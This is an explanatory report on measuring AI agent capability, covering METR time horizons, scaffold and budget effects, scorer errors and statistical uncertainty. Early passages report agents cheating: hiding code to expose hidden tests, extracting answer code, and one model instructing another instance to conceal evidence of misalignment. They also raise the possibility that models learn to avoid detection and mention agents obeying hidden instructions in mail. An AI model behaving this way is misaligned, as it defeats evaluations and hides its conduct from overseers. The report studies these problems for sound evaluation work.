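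Small faults like these can matter a lot. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reports a warning from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a guide to building sound agent tests, that design choices can under- or overestimate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. At those extremes, a true success rate of 30% would be reported as zero or 60%. A typical fault will do less damage.

Agents can also exploit the scorer. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

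METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same kind of scaffold, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted it:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discards those runs, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

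METR normally counts a run in which the agent cheated as a failure. It also calculated results with these runs counted as successes and with them discarded, but did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate an agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly, while counting it as success overstates that ability. Discarding the runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

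The problem affected more than one model. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered tasks that take people more than eight hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed the runs scored as successes on these tasks and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that in such runs the agent "had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated". If an agent passed half of its long tasks and 16% of those passes were illegitimate, its real success rate would be 42%. The share of illegitimate passes may be higher than METR found, since reviewers can reject only the cheating they recognise.

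That 16% would be unreliable as a standard correction for the next agent, because models differ and METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often they cheat. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would make their scores easier to trust, but METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. A low rate is therefore most convincing when reviewers have looked hard for less obvious cases.

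### Memory, delegation and other agents

Some errors come from testing an agent without the long sessions or accumulated experience it would have in use. A clean start made GPT-5.4 look more dependable than it was in the long sessions that Froger and colleagues ran. It can also hide an agent's ability to learn from experience. How much an agent learns depends partly on the software that manages its memory. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) measures how well agents learn in unfamiliar environments, and tests the same model in several set-ups. Kimi K3 reached a higher maximum score in OpenCode, a coding scaffold, than with any of three methods designed to help agents improve from past attempts, and it cost less. Those methods call the model for every action and repeatedly feed old interactions or stored memories back to it. With one of them, EvoTest, the model generated more than three times as many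 tokens as it did with OpenCode. A tester who tried only EvoTest would have underrated Kimi K3, and a tight token cap could have made the error worse.

Delegation raises a different problem, because an agent that can start copies of itself may succeed where a single run fails. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the possible gain by splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, success rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On the software and mathematics tests, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. The higher figures also apply only if someone can pick out the right answer from the ten attempts.

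An agent might instead pass each job to whichever model suits it best. *The Capability Frontier* estimates what testing one model at a time misses, using 21 models and 16 benchmarks. At the same cost as the best single model, choosing among models cut errors by 54%, and also allowing several runs cut them by 82%. Choosing well is hard in practice. On graduate-level science questions, Guedes de Souza and Panisson calculated that a perfect choice among their four models would have raised accuracy from 20.3% to 39.2%, but the selector they built reached 22.9%. A single-model test can therefore badly understate what a delegating agent can do, though the agent may miss most of the theoretical gain.

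Safety tests that leave out the other agents usually underestimate the risk. If each agent in a team of 20 has an independent 1% chance of leaking a password during a job, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If one agent's bad habits spread to others, as they did in *Agents of Chaos*, the leaks are no longer independent, and one incident can become many. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Such behaviour cannot appear in a test with only one instance.

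Tests of this kind are beginning to appear. Koch and Wellbrock describe one, MultiAgentBench, which scores how well agents collaborate and compete by checking whether they reach milestones. But its designers set up the teams, so the test differs considerably from a case where a personal agent gets an email from a stranger's agent.

### Checks for the first few days

Finding errors in the budget, scaffold and scorer is easier than building a realistic social world for a new agent, which an evaluator can't do in a week. The quickest way to start is to read some transcripts. AISI usually reports average pass rates, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that these can hide important differences. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use. An agent that declines a hacking task,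 or whose tools are broken, gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. A refusal or a broken tool can therefore make the agent look less capable than it is, and the transcript usually shows why.

The evaluator should also vary the budget, which does not always require a new run for each limit. McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt up to a high token limit, recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, and worked out what the score would have been at lower limits. This method is less reliable if an agent knows its limit and plans around it.

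They also give a simple way to tell whether the curve has levelled off. If y(B) is the score in percentage points at budget B, and C is the highest budget tested, the remaining growth is

g = (y(C) − y(C/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Growth here is the gain from the last doubling of tokens, converted into points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call growth below 1 point weak, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. With only 20 tasks, one extra success adds 5 points, so a small trial can reveal a steep curve but can't establish that a curve is flat. A flat curve may also mean that the scaffold is limiting the agent.

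Raising the budget has a practical limit. In a study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first fell as the budget grew, then rose as agents continued after a fatal error or kept pursuing a fruitless approach. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible starting point when money is short, though agents may solve more tasks with a larger one.

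Next, the evaluator should run the same tasks in at least two scaffolds, ideally the product's own and a general-purpose one. METR uses practice tasks to choose from several scaffolds, including ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, because tuning a scaffold on the test tasks would inflate the score. A paired comparison, like the one between Vivaria and Inspect, needs far fewer tasks than two unrelated tests.

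Finally, someone should re-score a sample by hand. METR's reviewers use language models and keyword searches to help flag suspicious runs. A random sample of 20 successes is quite informative as a first check. If 16% of all successes were illegitimate, a reviewer who recognised every case of cheating would have a 1 − 0.84^20, or about 97%, chance of finding at least one. Finding none would still be compatible with a rate of nearly 14% at the 95% confidence level. The sample should also include some failures, because a scorer that rejects good work is just as easy to miss.

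## What does a score mean when an agent outgrows the test?

Careful scoring stops helping once an agent passes nearly everything in the test. The test is then saturated, so its hardest tasks no longer separate the strongest agents. On an ordinary benchmark this is easy to see, because scores bunch up near 100%. METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours, has no maximum, so the method keeps producing larger numbers after the hard tasks have run out. The warning sign there is a very wide confidence interval.

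### From test runs to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. These tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR calculates the human time for each task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours (the ordinary average would be 2.5). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. The people METR pays have never seen the project before, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knows the code would probably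 be faster.

Next, METR marks each of the agent's runs on a task as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the task's human time, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

METR fits h and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

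Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the other horizon that METR publishes:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which are close to the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099 and the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. With the same h and a steeper slope of β = 1, it would be three hours. So an agent with a "12-hour horizon" may be dependable only on jobs of up to a little over an hour, and even then only in the weak sense of succeeding four times out of five.

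Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the second is not an independent measurement. In a note METR published, one of the method's main authors points out that doing better on the hardest tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because it tilts the whole curve. The note also says that METR can't estimate a 99% horizon without a much larger test, which would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

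The 50% figure also averages over very different tasks. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses such an agent for the same job every day will usually find that it either always works or always fails.

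Finally, METR uses a bootstrap to calculate the confidence interval. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It does the same with the tasks inside each family and the runs of each task, then refits the curve to the resampled data. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting values of h form the interval. The interval shows how much h might have changed with a different sample of similar tasks. It doesn't account for a badly chosen curve, systematic errors in the human times, or other kinds of work.

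### Why the upper limit runs away

A run is most informative when the agent is about as likely to pass as to fail. For a given slope, the information one run gives about h is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task the agent passes half the time and about 0.02 for one it passes 98% of the time. About 13 runs of the second task therefore give as much information as one run of the first. As an agent improves, more of the tasks become easy for it, and the estimate of h comes to depend on a few failures on the longest tasks.

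Suppose the test has ten long tasks, each from a different family, and the agent always passes eight and always fails two. A random redraw of ten has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of containing neither failed task. In those redraws, no failures at the long end pull the curve down, so the fitted h can be enormous. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the value that only 2.5% of redraws exceed, so having 11% of them enormous makes the limit enormous too. With 20 such tasks and four failures, the success rate would be the same, but only 0.8^20, or 1.2%, of redraws would miss every failure, and the upper limit would be an ordinary number again. The lower limit is hardly affected, because almost every redraw includes plenty of tasks that the agent passed.

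METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect. With the original tasks, METR estimated the model's horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. (METR's publications give slightly different limits for this estimate, probably because the redraws are random.) The long tasks added in the January 2026 revision raised the estimate only to 320 minutes but narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

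A shortage of tasks also makes a score easier to inflate. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025. The task topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally. A reader replied that horizons also grew over six years of earlier models and in other datasets, which would be much harder to fake.

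### From 14.5 hours to "at least 16"

On 20 February 2026, METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected the figure to about 12 hours, without running the agent again. The error was in the curve fitting, which penalized large values of β. Such penalties are commonly used to stop a fit from following noise, but this one made every curve a little too shallow, so each fell to 50% at too long a task length.

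A simple calculation gives roughly the same size of correction. If an agent passes 80% of tasks that last 71 minutes, its curve reaches 50% at 12 hours with β = 0.6 and at nearly 15 hours with β = 0.55. This is only an approximation because the real penalty also moved the 80% point. For an agent in the middle of the test's range, many tasks on both sides of h would constrain the curve, but Opus 4.6 was near the end of the range because the test had no task longer than 30 hours.

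On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The result is best read as a lower limit. It rules out the possibility that Mythos Preview is about as capable as Opus 4.5, but it can't show which of two models above 16 hours is better, or how long the next doubling took. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

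METR's later assessments drew on other evidence. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on material from the developer, Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with background from its own earlier reports. It also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few newer tests. In one, the agent had to carry out open-ended research and write it up. Another was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. This evidence is broader than a single time horizon, but most of it came from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary before METR approved it.

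### How much depends on the analysis

The March 2026 correction raised concerns about other possible errors, and later that month METR published an analysis of its own modelling choices. The analysis focused on Opus 4.6, then the strongest model by 50% horizon. The table shows what the same test runs imply under different choices.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Original fit, with the penalty | About 14.5 hours |
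| Corrected fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| No human time allowed to exceed 8 hours | Roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | About 9 hours |
| Corrected fit, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the fourth row, the agent's headline 50% horizon falls by about three hours even though more of its tasks are counted as passed. METR's curve gives a strong agent an almost certain chance of passing a two-minute task, but real agents occasionally fail one. Such a failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate it, and the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed these failures, the 50% horizon therefore fell, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than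 two hours.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, including some that tolerate occasional slips and some that assume no particular shape. Estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that this simpler version beats METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Estimating a separate slope for each agent seems to add more noise than information.

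The private-task result has a different cause. About 15% of the tasks are public, and a model might have seen them in training. Leaving these out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, mostly because of its results on RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed one of these tasks every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it.

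Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks gave no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model also does well on similar optimisation work elsewhere, so the scores seem genuine. The headline figure is still fragile, because a few tasks out of 228 can move it by almost five hours even without cheating.

METR was least sure about the human times. Using tasks that several people had completed, it estimated that 80% of individual times lie within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For expert estimates, the factor is four. These errors don't average out among the longest tasks. A task can be labeled 20 hours because it is very long, but also because the people who completed it were slow or an expert guessed too high. The longest tasks in the set are therefore probably shorter than their labels, and an agent that passes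 them gets too much credit.

METR used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate") to estimate how much noise in the human times inflates the horizon. It added extra noise to those times, measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew, and extended the trend back to zero noise. The adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. This extrapolation is shaky because nobody has data with less noise than the real data. METR said it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

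According to the March analysis, reasonable choices generally produce estimates within the published intervals, and task selection is a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But an interval can be wide enough to contain the true value and still be centred in the wrong place. Nearly all the alternatives lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6, so anyone who needed a single number in March should probably have chosen one below 12 hours.

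It is hard to say how far below, because at least one correction raises the estimate. METR leaves out failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler took them into account, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that, and horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The corrections for noise and for failures are similar in size, so making only one could leave the estimate further from the truth than making neither. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

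Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that equal multiples of human time mean equal steps in difficulty. Using data on 26 models, they estimated how hard each task was for AI and plotted this against the time it takes humans. The line rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed may reflect this flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

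### Why the trend is sturdier, and where it stops being so

ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% despite all these revisions, which makes sense because the trend covers such a large range. Suppose horizons appeared to double ten times over some period, but the final estimate was twice as high as it should have been. The true number of doublings is then nine, and the true doubling time is only 11% longer than estimated. The METR author's note makes the same argument about the original results, in which task lengths spanned a factor of about 10,000. The author considered the long-run slope far more important than any single model's horizon, and could not say whether the true horizon for Opus 4.5 was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

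The argument is weaker over short periods. If the best horizon appears to have doubled twice but the final estimate is double the true value, the horizon has really doubled only once, and the true doubling time is twice as long as it appears. Most of the longest tasks have no measured human time, and according to the author's note, a colleague was concerned that METR could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

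A trend that fits past results can also leave future ones uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to METR's data. All four matched the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The METR author cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The model includes a number for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. Changing that number can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050, and METR's data provide little evidence about which value is right.

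### The update of November 2026

METR responded to saturation with a harder test. In early 2026, a METR staff member had doubted that this would work, writing in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create enough new software tasks of a similar kind to keep measuring horizons until the end of the year. The staff member guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

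The update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

The 27-hour figure can't easily be compared with earlier ones, because the new tasks are different and the May figure for Mythos Preview was only a lower limit of 16 hours. A direct comparison would suggest less than one doubling in six months, which would be a sharp slowdown. The new figure also doesn't show that the guess of 100 was wrong, because that guess was about the older kind of software task.

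The new doubling time of 3.6 months needs similar care. With the January tasks, METR had found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. The November figure lies between the two, so it suggests that progress is speeding up when compared with the first and slowing down when compared with the second. All three figures support the conclusion that horizons on this kind of work have been doubling every three to four and a half months.

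Results on work that needs judgement were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Models had still improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. If both findings about evaluation design are right, the bar must be lower than usefulness.

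These tasks have no answer key, so METR can't turn them into a horizon in the same way. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on them. Developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is much easier when a computer can check them, as in coding and mathematics. The METR author's note concludes that any task a computer can grade could also be used for training, so a test made only of such tasks will tend to overstate what agents can do elsewhere.

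### Do long horizons carry over to real work?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the overstatement is very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026), he compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own employees use AI. At 80% success, he put the best horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those two horizons about 12 and 9 minutes.

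The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction, not a METR measurement. It converts a model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, into an 80% horizon. METR's 27 hours is for 50% success, and the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence. When Naam used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios dropped to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Much of the headline gap therefore comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models that each company was using.

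OpenAI's own figures allow a more direct check. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If we treat these tasks as about 2.8 hours long, the geometric mean of the range, and add the 12-minute horizon at 80% success, we have the two points needed to solve METR's equation. The result is a slope, β, of about 0.58 and a 50% horizon of about 2.1 hours. The slope is almost the same as Opus 4.6's, so the two figures look consistent.

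By this estimate, METR's 27 hours is about 13 times OpenAI's horizon on its own work. That gap would badly mislead anyone who planned a project around the 27 hours, though it is only about a tenth of 133. The comparison is rough because METR's best result and OpenAI's data may come from different models. OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

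Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing far more slowly than the forecasts, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks don't fit that picture well. Its success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, half the October figure. If the slope stayed at 0.58, the 50% horizon grew about sixfold in seven months, doubling every 2.7 months. With a steeper slope of 1, it would have doubled every 4.6 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two. Employees may have changed which tasks they give agents over that time, so this is weak evidence about the exact rate, but it gives no sign that horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

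*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 report by the news site Decrypt, says that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. This supports Naam's view that agents do much less alone than a long horizon suggests. But the report doesn't give a task length, so it can't be used to check the 9-minute figure.

Evidence from outside the big developers also favours Naam on the main point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the group's own index, met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR itself warns that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

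The best reply to Naam is that the gap exists but may come partly from measuring task length differently. METR counts the hours a capable person new to the project would need, and says this probably overestimates how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. If OpenAI's staff estimate how long they would take themselves, they might count a task that METR would label as six hours as two.

Another part may come from tasks that nobody could have finished, an objection that Naam takes up in an addendum. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its test, but people at work sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible. Nobody has published how often this happens, but suppose it is true of 15% of the tasks that employees hand over. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With β = 0.6, this shrinks the 80% horizon to a tenth of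 what it would be on the possible tasks alone, but it shrinks the 50% horizon by less than half. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing test results with workplace results.

Naam is therefore right that a METR horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job a company can hand over, but wrong to treat the gap as proof that the chart is mistaken. The chart measures well-specified software work, and METR has found gaps of this size before. When it applied the same method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a 27-hour software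 horizon would be 16 to 40 minutes for screen-based tasks. Models have improved since that comparison, so the ratio may have changed, and a browser agent needs its own test before anyone quotes a horizon for it.

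## How wide should the uncertainty be for an unfamiliar type?

The first test of a new type of agent is likely to be small. A tester may have a dozen tasks, time for a few runs of each, and scores from other types that may not be a useful guide. The tester still has to say how far the result could be from the truth, but the usual formulas give too narrow a range.

### What a standard interval covers

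Suppose an inbox agent passes 48% of its test runs. If the tester ran the same tasks again, the score would change a little, because agents don't behave identically every time. It would also change if the tester wrote different tasks of the same kind. Both are forms of sampling error, which the tester can reduce by running each task more times and writing more tasks. But the tasks may not resemble the agent's real work, and repeating them doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

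Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the sampling error. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance of the average score = v/M + q/(M × N)

Here v measures how much the agent's true success rate varies between tasks, and q measures how unpredictable a single run is on an average task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

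They simulated an agent on 20 tasks with 20 runs of each, and it scored 48.25%. Treating all 400 runs as separate evidence gave a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 2.5 percentage points, and so a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. Taking account of which runs shared a task gave 7.3 points and an interval of about 34% to 63%. In their simulation v is 1/12 and q is 1/6, so the formula also gives the expected result of spending the runs differently:

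| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | 6.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

The simulation produced 7.3 instead of 6.8 because it used one random set of tasks. An uncertainty of 2.5 points would have been right for 400 different tasks, but with only 20, even unlimited runs barely reduce the uncertainty. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that testers of computer-use agents make this mistake when they resample only the runs. It recommends resampling the scenarios too, much as METR resamples task families.

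Whether to use the wider interval depends on the claim. *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 guide from NIST, the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on the exact questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", the score across all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is nearly always the one a buyer cares about.

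Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, and with an unfamiliar agent nobody knows whether the questions it will face in use are similar. Suppose a tester sends an inbox agent 60 ordinary messages and it handles them all well. None of them contains hidden instructions, but the agent would obey any that did. If 10% of its real mail contains such instructions, it will fail on that 10%, and testing it on 60,000 more ordinary messages would not have revealed the problem. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate with another mix, unless the tester assumes some link between them.

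*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this limit matters in practice. It measures how reliably agent benchmarks rank the underlying models, with reliability defined as the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between models. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, reliability was 0.148, and unlimited similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Those results came from just two scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold affected which models looked best. Across the nine benchmarks in the main analysis, unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 to reliability.

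### No failures in sixty runs

The simplest formula for the standard error is unreliable when a test finds no failures. Suppose an agent finishes 60 independent runs without leaking a password. The formula multiplies the observed failure rate by the success rate, so it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which is too narrow to believe.

The exact binomial method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids this. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The tester finds the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

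upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 runs, the bound is about 4.9%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 60 without a failure. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound for n runs is roughly 3/n, which gives 5% here. Kaur credits this shortcut, the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

The bound falls slowly. It takes 299 clean runs to get it below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms in software that detects AI-written text, and adds two warnings. The 95% means that the method gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated audits, not that there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound from one audit. The tester must also fix the number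 of runs in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the calculation invalid.

The more common problem is that the runs aren't independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs in simulation, gets independent runs by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances each time. That is easy in a simulator, but tasks for an agent take work to write, so testers reuse the same ones.

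If the 60 runs are really 12 tasks with five runs each, and an agent that passes a task once always passes it, the repeats add no information. Then n is 12 and the bound rises to about 22%. This is plausible. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, reports that on most tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistants, repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

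For cases in between, a tester can estimate how much information the repeated runs add. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the usual correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, 60 runs count as 20, which gives a bound of about 14%. Kaur calls the correction a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own failure rate. That model gives about 11% here, and either figure is better than the 4.9% that comes from treating all 60 runs as independent.

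The choice of what to count can greatly change how wide the uncertainty is. For *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), Zhu and Chang ran nearly 3.5 million simulated episodes of a decision-making system, partly to measure how often their method would flag a healthy component as faulty. It never did. They based their safety claim on the 20 distinct components they could assess, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of false flags. Counting a component separately at each level of demand would have given 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%, but those cases came from the same 20 components.

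None of these bounds allows for work unlike the test. One way to add an allowance is to guess the largest share of real work, s, that the test might have missed, and assume that the agent fails on all of it. The overall failure rate is then at most

s + (1 − s) × upper bound

With s at 20% and the bound at 4.9%, the result is about 24%. More runs can reduce the bound but not s. The 20% is a judgement, but stating it openly lets somebody who knows more about inboxes argue for another figure.

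When testers can't do thousands of runs, they can learn more by choosing a test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones than by adding runs. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the tester were deciding between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative. For a new type of agent, a tester would have to measure them on examples known to be safe and unsafe, which may not exist yet.

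### From five known types to a sixth

Sometimes a decision about a new type comes before any test of it, and the only evidence is how other types have done. Suppose five known types score 52, 60, 63, 68 and 77 on comparable tests. Their average is 64 and their standard deviation, s, is 9.3. There are two intervals to choose from:

interval for the average = 64 ± t × s/√5

prediction interval for a sixth type = 64 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/5)

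With five scores, t is 2.776 for a 95% interval. The average of all types like these lies between about 52 and 76, while one new type could score from about 36 to 92. The second interval is wider because it includes the differences between types as well as the uncertainty about the average. With 20 known types and the same spread, the average would be known to within about 4 points, but the prediction for one more type would still be uncertain by 20 points either way.

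Published results show the same gap. Milletarì and Kundu report the success rates of one model, Qwen-3.8-27b, in five areas of business, with about 100 tasks in each. The rates were 53.4% for booking, 47.9% for car insurance, 45.7% for consulting, 64.0% for retail and 47.9% for banking support. Applying the formulas above to those figures gives three quite different ranges:

| Claim | 95% interval |
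|---|---|
| Average for tasks like these, in these five areas | 49% to 55% |
| Average across all business areas like these | 43% to 61% |
| Score in a sixth area | 29% to 74% |

A company in a sixth line of business that relied on the first row would be far too confident, even though the test had 507 tasks. The lines of business are all areas of work for one agent, so results could vary more between different types of agent.

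A prediction interval depends on the sixth type coming from the same population as the first five and, with so few scores, on the scores following a bell curve. The first assumption is doubtful when that type is new. If the five known types all start each job with no memory of earlier ones and the sixth remembers everything, the five scores give no information about the effect of memory. The range of 36 to 92 is then better treated as a minimum width than as a cautious estimate.

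### Borrowing from other types

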